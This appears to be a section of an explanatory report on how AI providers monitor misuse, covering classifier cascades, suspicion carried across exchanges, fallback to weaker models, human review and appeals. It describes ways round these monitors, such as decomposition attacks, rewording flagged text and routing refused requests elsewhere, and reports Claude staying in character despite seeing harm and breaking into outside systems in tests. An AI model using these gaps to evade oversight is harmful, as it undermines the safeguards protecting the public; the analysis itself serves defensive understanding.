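OpenAI also runs two stages, but its first stage checks a message's topic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier determines whether the message is about either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, the system escalates it to a safety reasoner, a specially trained model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. The reasoner determines which part of OpenAI's list of threats the response belongs to, if any, and blocks the response if that part counts as high risk.

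A topic is much easier to recognise than an intention, and an attacker can't change the topic by claiming to be a student. But the filter escalates nearly everything biologists and security engineers ask, so the second stage, which takes more compute, has to do most of the sorting of harmful requests from honest ones. Cunningham and colleagues identify this as the main difference from their own cascade, whose first stage already looks for attempts to get round the safeguards.

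That difference has narrowed since GPT-5.6, when OpenAI added classifiers that read the protected model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check reads the text, then either blocks the answer or resumes the stream. OpenAI uses this method for higher-risk cases and trains separate classifiers for each model.

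The two companies also combine their classifiers differently. In OpenAI's topic stage, an alarm from any classifier escalates the message. If two classifiers each flagged 5% of harmless messages independently, the system would escalate 9.75% of them. Anthropic averages its two scores before deciding whether to refuse, so a low score from one check can offset a high score from the other. OpenAI's rule suits escalation because a missed escalation can't be corrected later, while a needless one only uses computing time. Averaging suits refusals, since a needless refusal affects the user.

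SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. Astra stopped 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. These figures include the model's own refusals as well as the monitor's blocks, so they don't measure the effect of the two stages alone.

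OpenAI's description of the threat includes decomposition attacks, in which a user combines permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools into a harmful workflow. But a topic filter is poorly suited to finding these steps individually. The request for a payroll notice concerns neither biology nor cybersecurity, so it would probably never reach the safety reasoner unless some other signal had drawn attention to the account.

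OpenAI's cheaper models don't have all of Astra's protections. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, added in late September, have the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a news article, the activation classifiers covered GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not Luna. These safeguards may have changed again since OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published a day after the system card, still lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's protections.

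### Carrying suspicion forward

Both cascades escalate within a single exchange. A flag can also change how the system evaluates later responses, and Bayes' rule gives the size of that change.

Take again a monitor with a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 1%, in traffic where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by 94, from about 1 to 10,000 to about 1 to 106. The provider wants odds of at least 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%, before it interrupts the user. The further evidence F that it needs is the target divided by the present odds:

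- Without a flag, F = (1/10) / (1/10,000) = 1,000.
- After a flag, F = (1/10) / (94/10,000) ≈ 11.

Without a flag, the next response would therefore have to be 1,000 times more likely to come from a harmful conversation than from a harmless one, but after a flag it would only have to be 11 times more likely.

If a system works with raw scores and they are properly calibrated, it can account for the flag by adding ln 94 ≈ 4.5 points to every later score or lowering its threshold by the same amount. A threshold of +4 would drop to −0.5, so a response that scored 0 would now trigger an alarm.

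In the phishing example, a flag might come when the user asks for the script that emails staff a link to the sign-in page. The user then asks the model to copy the collected passwords to an outside address and delete the original. Suppose attackers make such a request 50 times as often as payroll offices do at this stage. The odds that the user is an attacker rise from 0.0094 to 0.47, a probability of 32%. Without the flag, the same request would have raised the probability to only 0.5%. If the user instead asks for a list of people who haven't signed in, which offices might request five times as often as attackers, the odds fall to about 0.0019, so a system that carries suspicion forward should also be able to lower it.

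All this assumes that the two checks make independent errors. Suppose that the check on the next response also catches 94% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the errors are independent, a second flag raises the probability of harm to 47%. But a security engineer whose work set off the first check is likely to set off the second as well. If the second check also flags half of the harmless conversations that the first one flagged, a second flag is only 94 / 50 = 1.9 times as likely on a harmful conversation as on one of these harmless ones, and the probability of harm is only 1.7%.

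Evidence from earlier messages is especially easy to count more than once, because those messages stay in the conversation and every later check includes them. Checking the same sign-in page five times provides no more evidence than checking it once. If the system adds the flag's 4.5 points to a score that already reflects the flagged text, it counts the same evidence twice.

A provider can avoid much of this difficulty by using the flag only to decide which check to run. It could send every later exchange in a flagged conversation straight to the second stage. If the probe escalates 5.5% of exchanges, and 1% of conversations are flagged from the start, the second stage would check about 6.4% of exchanges instead of 5.5% (0.99 × 0.055 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.064), increasing its compute use by about 17%. The second stage could then assess each exchange independently of the flag, and an honest user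 would notice little more than a delay.

### How long a flag lasts in practice

The providers document parts of such a system, but not the calculation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that for accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests and the monitoring systems read more context. OpenAI trained the stricter behaviour into the model as a second setting, and says this setting rules out most of the dual-use cybersecurity work (work with both good and bad uses) that Astra normally allows. Astra has a similar setting for biology.

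The wider context matters most for decomposition attacks, since it could give the monitor earlier sub-tasks that it would otherwise lack. OpenAI says it has improved how Astra's safeguards handle context from several conversations, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that a user's behaviour could already trigger an automated review of that user's other conversations with GPT-5.6. But the account has to look risky before the monitor checks other conversations, so the wider search may never happen if every sub-task seems innocent in its own conversation.

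For biology, OpenAI relies partly on the expectation that an attacker will need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single response that slips past one layer. Each step gives the monitors another chance to catch the attacker, and a stricter setting after the first flag would make the later steps harder. This reasoning fits a long laboratory project better than a phishing attack that needs five short answers.

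The system card doesn't say how long an account stays under stricter checks. OpenAI writes only that its thresholds and practices vary by product and will keep changing. Anthropic says it may "temporarily" make detection more sensitive for repeat offenders, but doesn't say for how long. The Constitutional Classifiers++ paper describes no stored flag that carries over from one exchange to the next.

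Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that after the system moves a user to a weaker model, the user can switch back at any time, but the checks may fire again if the original request is still in the conversation. Editing the message often helps. In this case, the checks fire again because the classifier rereads the flagged text, so removing that text may prevent it. This helps users whose harmless questions were flagged, but it also helps attackers looking for a wording that passes.

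Stored traffic lasts longer than the text in a conversation. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring 30 days of storage for all traffic on its most capable class of models, including traffic from business customers, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. A monitor can normally reread the original traffic only from the past 30 days, but users can't infer from this limit how long Anthropic keeps a flag or a risk score.

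### Fallback to a less capable model

Instead of refusing a suspicious request, a provider can have a weaker model answer it. When Fable 5 launched, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable 5's classifiers flagged, and the user saw a notice. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. For cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the idea is that the weaker model can give an honest user a decent answer without giving an attacker the newest and most dangerous abilities.

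Fallback also justifies a lower threshold, because a mistaken fallback harms an honest user less than a mistaken refusal. If stopping an attack does 999 times as much good as a mistaken refusal does harm, the provider should refuse at a 0.1% probability of harm. If a weaker answer does only a tenth as much harm to an honest user as a refusal, and fallback stops the attacker just as well, the threshold drops to about 0.01%. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's classifiers triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions.

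Biologists could expect far more fallbacks, because Anthropic had deliberately arranged for most requests in biology and chemistry to fall back. It no longer trusted a narrow list of forbidden subjects to stop well-resourced attackers. Even a rule this broad has little reason to cover "What is protein?", the question that triggered a fallback in a reporter's test.

Independent testers had trouble too. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a news article on tests of the model, charts how often Fable 5 fell back to another model on various benchmarks. The rate was 100% on one of them, ProgramBench. Testers also couldn't always tell which model they had measured. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs for it.

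When developers used the model through Anthropic's API, a flagged request produced a refusal, with no automatic fallback to another model. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain how developers can detect the refusal and have Opus 4.8 answer instead, either on Anthropic's servers or from their own software. A program that sends out sub-tasks can therefore detect a blocked request and still get an answer if its developer has set up fallback.

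The main limitation of fallback against decomposition attacks is that Opus 4.8 still answers, and it can write a sign-in page or a mailing script as well as the attacker needs. Fallback therefore does little against someone whose sub-tasks are all easy, though it protects against someone who needs the strongest model for a difficult step, such as finding an unknown weakness in software.

Fallback may even loosen the checks on later responses. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and that model has its own safeguards, set to match its abilities. A biology conversation that leaves Fable 5 can therefore continue under narrower classifiers than the ones that flagged it. To increase scrutiny as well as switch to a weaker model, a provider would have to record the fallback as a flag on the conversation or account and use that flag when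 checking later responses.

### The dispute over hidden degradation

Anthropic's original plan, described in the system card, was to make Fable 5's answers subtly worse, in a way the user could not see, if a prompt appeared to be aimed at developing frontier language models. Understanding AI infers that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China, using Claude to build competing models.

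There is a security argument for secrecy, although Understanding AI doesn't attribute it to Anthropic. An attacker who sees a notice knows exactly which request set off the classifier and can reword it until the notice stops appearing. Without a notice, someone who receives a slightly worse answer can't easily tell whether a safeguard or an ordinary mistake caused it.

Honest users can't tell either, and this was the main complaint. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and argued that a model is misaligned if it becomes less intelligent without notifying him. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Other critics said that academic researchers could no longer trust their benchmark results or do research in the public interest. False positives were common on Fable 5, so some people outside the intended group would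 surely have received degraded answers too, and they would have had no reason to appeal.

Anthropic gave way the day after the launch and announced that requests for help with frontier model development would also switch visibly to Opus 4.8. The restriction remained, and the classifier could still be wrong about what a user was doing, but the user would now know about the switch and could complain.

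### Later changes to fallback

After the launch, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards. It later restored access and has since adjusted the fallback rules several times. The table combines the Fable page with Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, as both stood in October 2026.

| Type of request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
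|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Frontier model development | An Opus model answers | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Distillation | An Opus model may answer | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

The restrictions depend on each model's abilities. Opus 5 answers biology questions itself because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 of the long research tasks that worry Anthropic most. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so the fallback has returned. Anthropic also updated Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026. The page now describes it as affecting a large fraction of dual-use queries, whereas the launch post described it as affecting most requests in biology and chemistry. Anthropic still advises professional biologists not to rely on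 the model.

The classifiers read everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious. This broad coverage helps catch harmful sub-tasks that arrive in a document or a tool result, but a security engineer may also lose access to the stronger model because of a web page that an agent opened.

If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose another model. Under either setting, Anthropic now charges for some requests that it blocks before the answer begins, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge applies to biology, distillation and frontier model development, where Anthropic says its false-positive rates are lowest. It doesn't apply to cybersecurity, which suggests that the classifiers there still block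 more honest users.

Anthropic has also started to consider who is asking. For Opus 5 and 5.5, it says it uses a range of "account trust signals" to help it block fewer legitimate requests, and verified organisations can apply for access with fewer restrictions. A good record can therefore make a request look less suspicious, just as an earlier flag can make it look more so. The page doesn't list the signals or their weights, so users can't tell whether an old false alarm still counts against them.

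## How flagged conversations are reviewed

Within seconds, a flag can change the next answer a user gets, but only a review can establish whether the user did anything wrong. In the phishing example, the user wants to email staff a link to a payroll sign-in page. A reviewer has to work out whether the user is a thief or works in a payroll office, and most of the evidence is outside the conversation.

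### From the queue to a decision

The flag on the payroll conversation enters a queue where most of the other flags are wrong, so reviewers need a priority score, like the one from Anthropic's self-assessment, to decide what to read first. This conversation belongs near the top. Anthropic's published enforcement figures don't show how long flags stay in the queue or how many people read them.

Software usually filters and condenses conversations before anyone reads them. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, quotes the most detailed description of this step, which covers how Anthropic looks for misconduct by Claude when its own staff use the model. A second stage removes common sources of false positives, a summarisation tool picks out the most worrying actions, and researchers read about 50 records a week. According to thezvi, the second stage cut false positives by a factor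 of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives. Anthropic summarises customers' interactions too, so the customer queue may work in a similar way.

A reviewer of the payroll conversation should read the original requests, since a summary may omit that the page saves passwords. The reviewer should then search for related activity, such as other conversations on the account or other accounts with the same payment card. This search can clear people as well as implicate them. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a victim's AI credentials and used them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, a case in which a reviewer who looked only at the account name would have blamed the victim.

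The reviewer then has to choose what to do. Anthropic (2026) lists warnings, suspensions and terminations on its *Transparency Hub*, but gives no rule for choosing among them. In the payroll case, a sensible reviewer might decide as follows:

| Decision | Finding that could justify it |
|---|---|
| Close the case | The page is on the company's own website, and the user works in its payroll office |
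| Warn the user | The office is real but is saving passwords it has no reason to keep |
| Restrict the account | The user's role is unclear, and the emails haven't gone out |
| Ban the account | The page imitates a company with which the user has no connection |
| Refer the case to the authorities | Employees have already entered their passwords on a fraudulent page |

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Reviewing each account for five minutes would have taken 950,000 hours, so people almost certainly didn't review most of these bans individually. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of flags, reviews, warnings or suspensions with this total, so outsiders can't work out how often a flag leads to a ban.

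Referrals are easiest to count for child sexual abuse. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers to children. These figures don't account for the remaining 254 reports. Most of the reports came from file matching, which requires much less judgement than working out the purpose of a series of harmless-looking requests.

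### What the misuse report found

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Several of its cases involve work whose individual parts looked ordinary.

| Case | What individual requests looked like | What the wider record contained |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance tools from Iran | Web development | Malware and fake sign-in pages, built through free accounts in 16 organisations |
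| Guided weapons in Yemen | Flight-control software | Three missile programmes and a failed test of a rocket |
| Procurement for Russian customers | Price quotes and supplier searches | Briefings on how to get round European trade controls |
| A network of dating apps | Role-play with a companion | More than 4,700 AI personas that talked to at least 25,000 people |

The Iranian case is similar to the payroll example. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards "performed less consistently" when the user broke up the work and continued it in later, smaller sessions. This case of real misuse is evidence for what Kothamasu and colleagues found in simulated attacks. But Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the fragmented work, so the size of the effect is unknown.

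Even a reviewer who read a whole exchange from the dating apps would have seen only an ordinary companion chatbot. The company behind the apps advertised its service as fully human and charged users to keep talking, but neither fact was visible in the exchanges. In a few of the cases that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, sometimes after a user had mentioned a serious illness, but stayed in character. Self-assessment might catch such cases because the model makes a separate judgement after it answers.

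Some reviews came too late to undo the damage. A consultant in Mali had used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform no longer needed Claude because it ran on local models. The group in Yemen had also built a simulation toolkit that it could use offline.

For most of the weapons cases, Anthropic says only that it found them through internal investigations into suspected weapons development, without explaining what prompted each investigation. The cases therefore show what investigators can establish once they start looking, but little about which monitor prompted them to look.

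### The chikungunya grant application

The biology section gives more detail on how a review proceeds. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause fever and severe pain for weeks or months. They proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to create or strengthen some property, in this case the virus's ability to spread and to evade the immune system.

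Anthropic had evidence that the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request. Anthropic still investigated because the application suggested that the researchers were civilians but listed a military research institute as the site of the work. Neither detail would appear in a request that only asked for help improving a paragraph about viral mutations.

The investigators then traced how such requests reached Claude and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Many of the scientists were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform hid the origin of its traffic, used a service that kept no record of the content, and sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them.

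Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and informed the authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days. Claude later helped edit outputs from the same chikungunya research, which led Anthropic to infer that the project had gone beyond a proposal. Those texts described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. That wording could be a disguise, or it could accurately describe some of the experiments.

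Much of this has an innocent explanation. Chikungunya has no licensed treatment, and Anthropic accepts that similar research could lead to better vaccines and drugs. Armies are interested in mosquito-borne diseases because soldiers catch them. A scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve would need a relay even for a harmless project, so using one is better evidence of breaking the access rules than of wanting a weapon.

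The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the scientists' research into a weapon. He still considered gain-of-function research at a military institution concerning. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that Anthropic said it had erred on the side of caution in all of its biology cases.

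That seems a fair reason to investigate but weak evidence of intent. Anthropic didn't need to establish intent to ban the accounts, because evading its regional restrictions was already a violation. It gave that reason for its bans in two other cases, which involved research on venoms and toxins.

By contrast, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour for a similar project on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The classifiers didn't block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although Anthropic notes that the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The suspicious evidence came from the account, which belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers and shared proxies with a group of banned accounts.

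Open requests for weapons are much easier to judge. Capital FM reported in *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) that Google had disclosed one in the same week, from a person who tried to get biological weapons instructions from its Gemini model. For the harder cases, Anthropic concludes that classifiers can't reliably identify intent and that providers should offer the most advanced biology abilities only to verified users. This would spare reviewers some guesswork, but it wouldn't help an honest scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't operate.

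### Eleven months without flag records

Reviewers can't follow up on a flag that the system never recorded. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* disclosed a gap of this kind on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. Both The Next Web and Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) report that about 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges there from May 2025 to April 2026 without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

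The cause was a marker, meant only for internal use, that switched off the blocking and reportedly the recording of alerts. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations, and outside vendors had vetted them. According to The Next Web, the report includes an admission that many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic plans for.

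Anthropic still had the transcripts, so Claude Sonnet 5 could search them afterwards. It rated 1,197 of them high risk. Staff read all 62 of these that came from neither Anthropic's own teams nor red-teaming, plus 30 of the 378 from red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations had potential for both good and bad uses.

The result for the 62 is reliable for that group, because staff read all of them. The sample of 30 from the 378 is much weaker evidence. Even if all 30 were harmless, as many as 34 of the 378 could have been malicious, at 95% confidence. Neither news account mentions anyone reading the transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag, which would include any malicious ones it missed.

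Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Their length is less reassuring if someone splits a harmful task across conversations, since each part can be short. Clubic reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible". The company also said that finding this gap made it more likely that similar ones exist.

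Anthropic learned of another problem on the contractor platforms only through an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the access the day it found out, but by then it had been open for several weeks.

### Checking conversations that nobody flagged

Reviewers who read only flagged conversations can measure a monitor's precision but not its recall. In the earlier example of a million conversations, 100 are harmful, and a monitor flags 94 of those along with 9,999 harmless ones. Reviewers who read every flagged conversation will find the 94, but they can't tell that six more are among the roughly 990,000 that weren't flagged.

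To find out, they have to read some of the unflagged ones. If a share q of these is harmful, a random sample of n contains at least one harmful conversation with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed attack, reviewers would have to read about 3/q conversations, where q is the fraction of conversations that are missed attacks. Here q is 6 in 990,000, or one in 165,000, so they would need about 495,000 conversations from traffic of this kind. At five minutes each, that would take more than 41,000 hours.

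A smaller sample can be badly misleading. Suppose the reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find no attacks. They can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 are attacks, but among 990,000 conversations there could be up to about 297 missed attacks. The monitor caught 94 attacks, so its recall could be anywhere from 24% (94 / (94 + 297)) to 100%.

Reviewers can find more missed attacks by sampling more heavily where they expect them. If five of the six missed attacks were among the 10,000 conversations that scored just below the threshold, the rate in that group would be one in 2,000, and a sample of about 6,000 would probably include at least one. To estimate the total number of misses, reviewers divide the number found in each group by the share of that group they read, then add the results. They still need to sample some low-scoring conversations, because a well-disguised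 decomposition attack may score well below the threshold.

Even a reviewer who opens one of these conversations may not recognise it as part of a harmful task, because a request for a mailing script looks as harmless to a person as to a classifier. The sample should include whole accounts as well as single conversations, so that reviewers can compare a user's requests.

Anthropic samples unflagged traffic when it monitors its own staff's use of Claude. In a passage quoted by thezvi, the company says it checks an additional 0.02% of all traffic, though not consistently. A sample this small is useful for detecting common failures, but not rare ones. At that rate, it would take about 2.5 billion exchanges to have a 95% chance of sampling a harm that occurs once in 165,000.

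Reviewers can also miss a case by searching the wrong records. Anthropic (2026) scanned about 141,000 transcripts for incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests, and found three. An automated search had selected those transcripts and missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, which Anthropic found only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A random sample of all stored transcripts would have been a useful check on the selection, although it could easily have missed a single incident.

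### Privacy, notice and appeal

Sampling unflagged traffic means examining the conversations of people nobody suspects. A provider can reduce the intrusion by having a model read the conversations first. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Claude read samples of conversations and answered fixed questions about them. The purpose was research, but a misuse team could work the same way and open only the conversations that seemed suspicious from the model's answers.

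Flagged users could object that Anthropic doesn't show them the verdicts of its self-assessment, so a security engineer could be flagged for months without a chance to explain. Business Today reports Anthropic's response that the system gathers no additional data and doesn't block anyone by itself. Keeping the verdicts secret also prevents attackers from rewording a request until the system stops flagging it.

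The company acted differently with Fable 5. In response to complaints about hidden changes to the model's answers, it made those changes visible. It still maintained that its restrictions did not affect "the vast majority of coding and ML work", according to Fortune (2026). A hidden flag that only queues a conversation for review does less harm than a hidden change to an answer. If the flag also makes later checks stricter, the user gets worse service without knowing why, and the case for telling them becomes much stronger.

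Staff access to flagged conversations and their longer storage also raise concerns. Business Today doesn't say which employees can open these conversations or how long they are kept. Investigators have good reason to keep the evidence in a confirmed case, but keeping a private conversation is harder to justify after a reviewer has decided the flag was a mistake.

Scientists are especially likely to be flagged by mistake. Anthropic has tried to reduce these errors by consulting internal and external experts, rewriting the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier, and retraining it to allow more harmless requests. That helps with flags based on content, but reviewers also look at who the user is. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and the scientists came under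 scrutiny because of where they worked.

Links between accounts can cause the same kind of unfairness. In a case involving software for Russian attack drones, Anthropic connected nine accounts to one group, although eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. Anthropic says it banned accounts associated with the group but doesn't say whether these included the eight. Banning all nine would make it harder for the group to continue, but it would also cut off work that broke no rule on weapons.

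Users who lose their accounts can appeal. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every nine or ten appeals. These figures don't show what share of all bans were wrong, because appeals equalled only 3.5% of bans. Someone who had opened thousands of fake accounts would have little reason to contest each ban. But some honest users surely gave up without appealing, so 42,000 can't be taken as the full number of mistakes. Users can appeal only after a ban, so someone who has been flagged without being told can't contest the flag.

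European Union law gives some users additional rights. Anthropic acknowledges that certain features of Claude.ai fall under the EU's Digital Services Act, and publishes reports on moderation and complaints for those features. The Act requires a hosting service to give reasons when it suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms. Larger online platforms must also offer a complaints process that doesn't rely on automation alone. Hosting services must notify the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

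American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, though it doesn't require them to search for it. Anthropic says it makes other referrals where appropriate, which leaves the decision largely to the company. The European duty to give reasons applies to restrictions, so it probably doesn't cover a flag that only sends a conversation to a reviewer.
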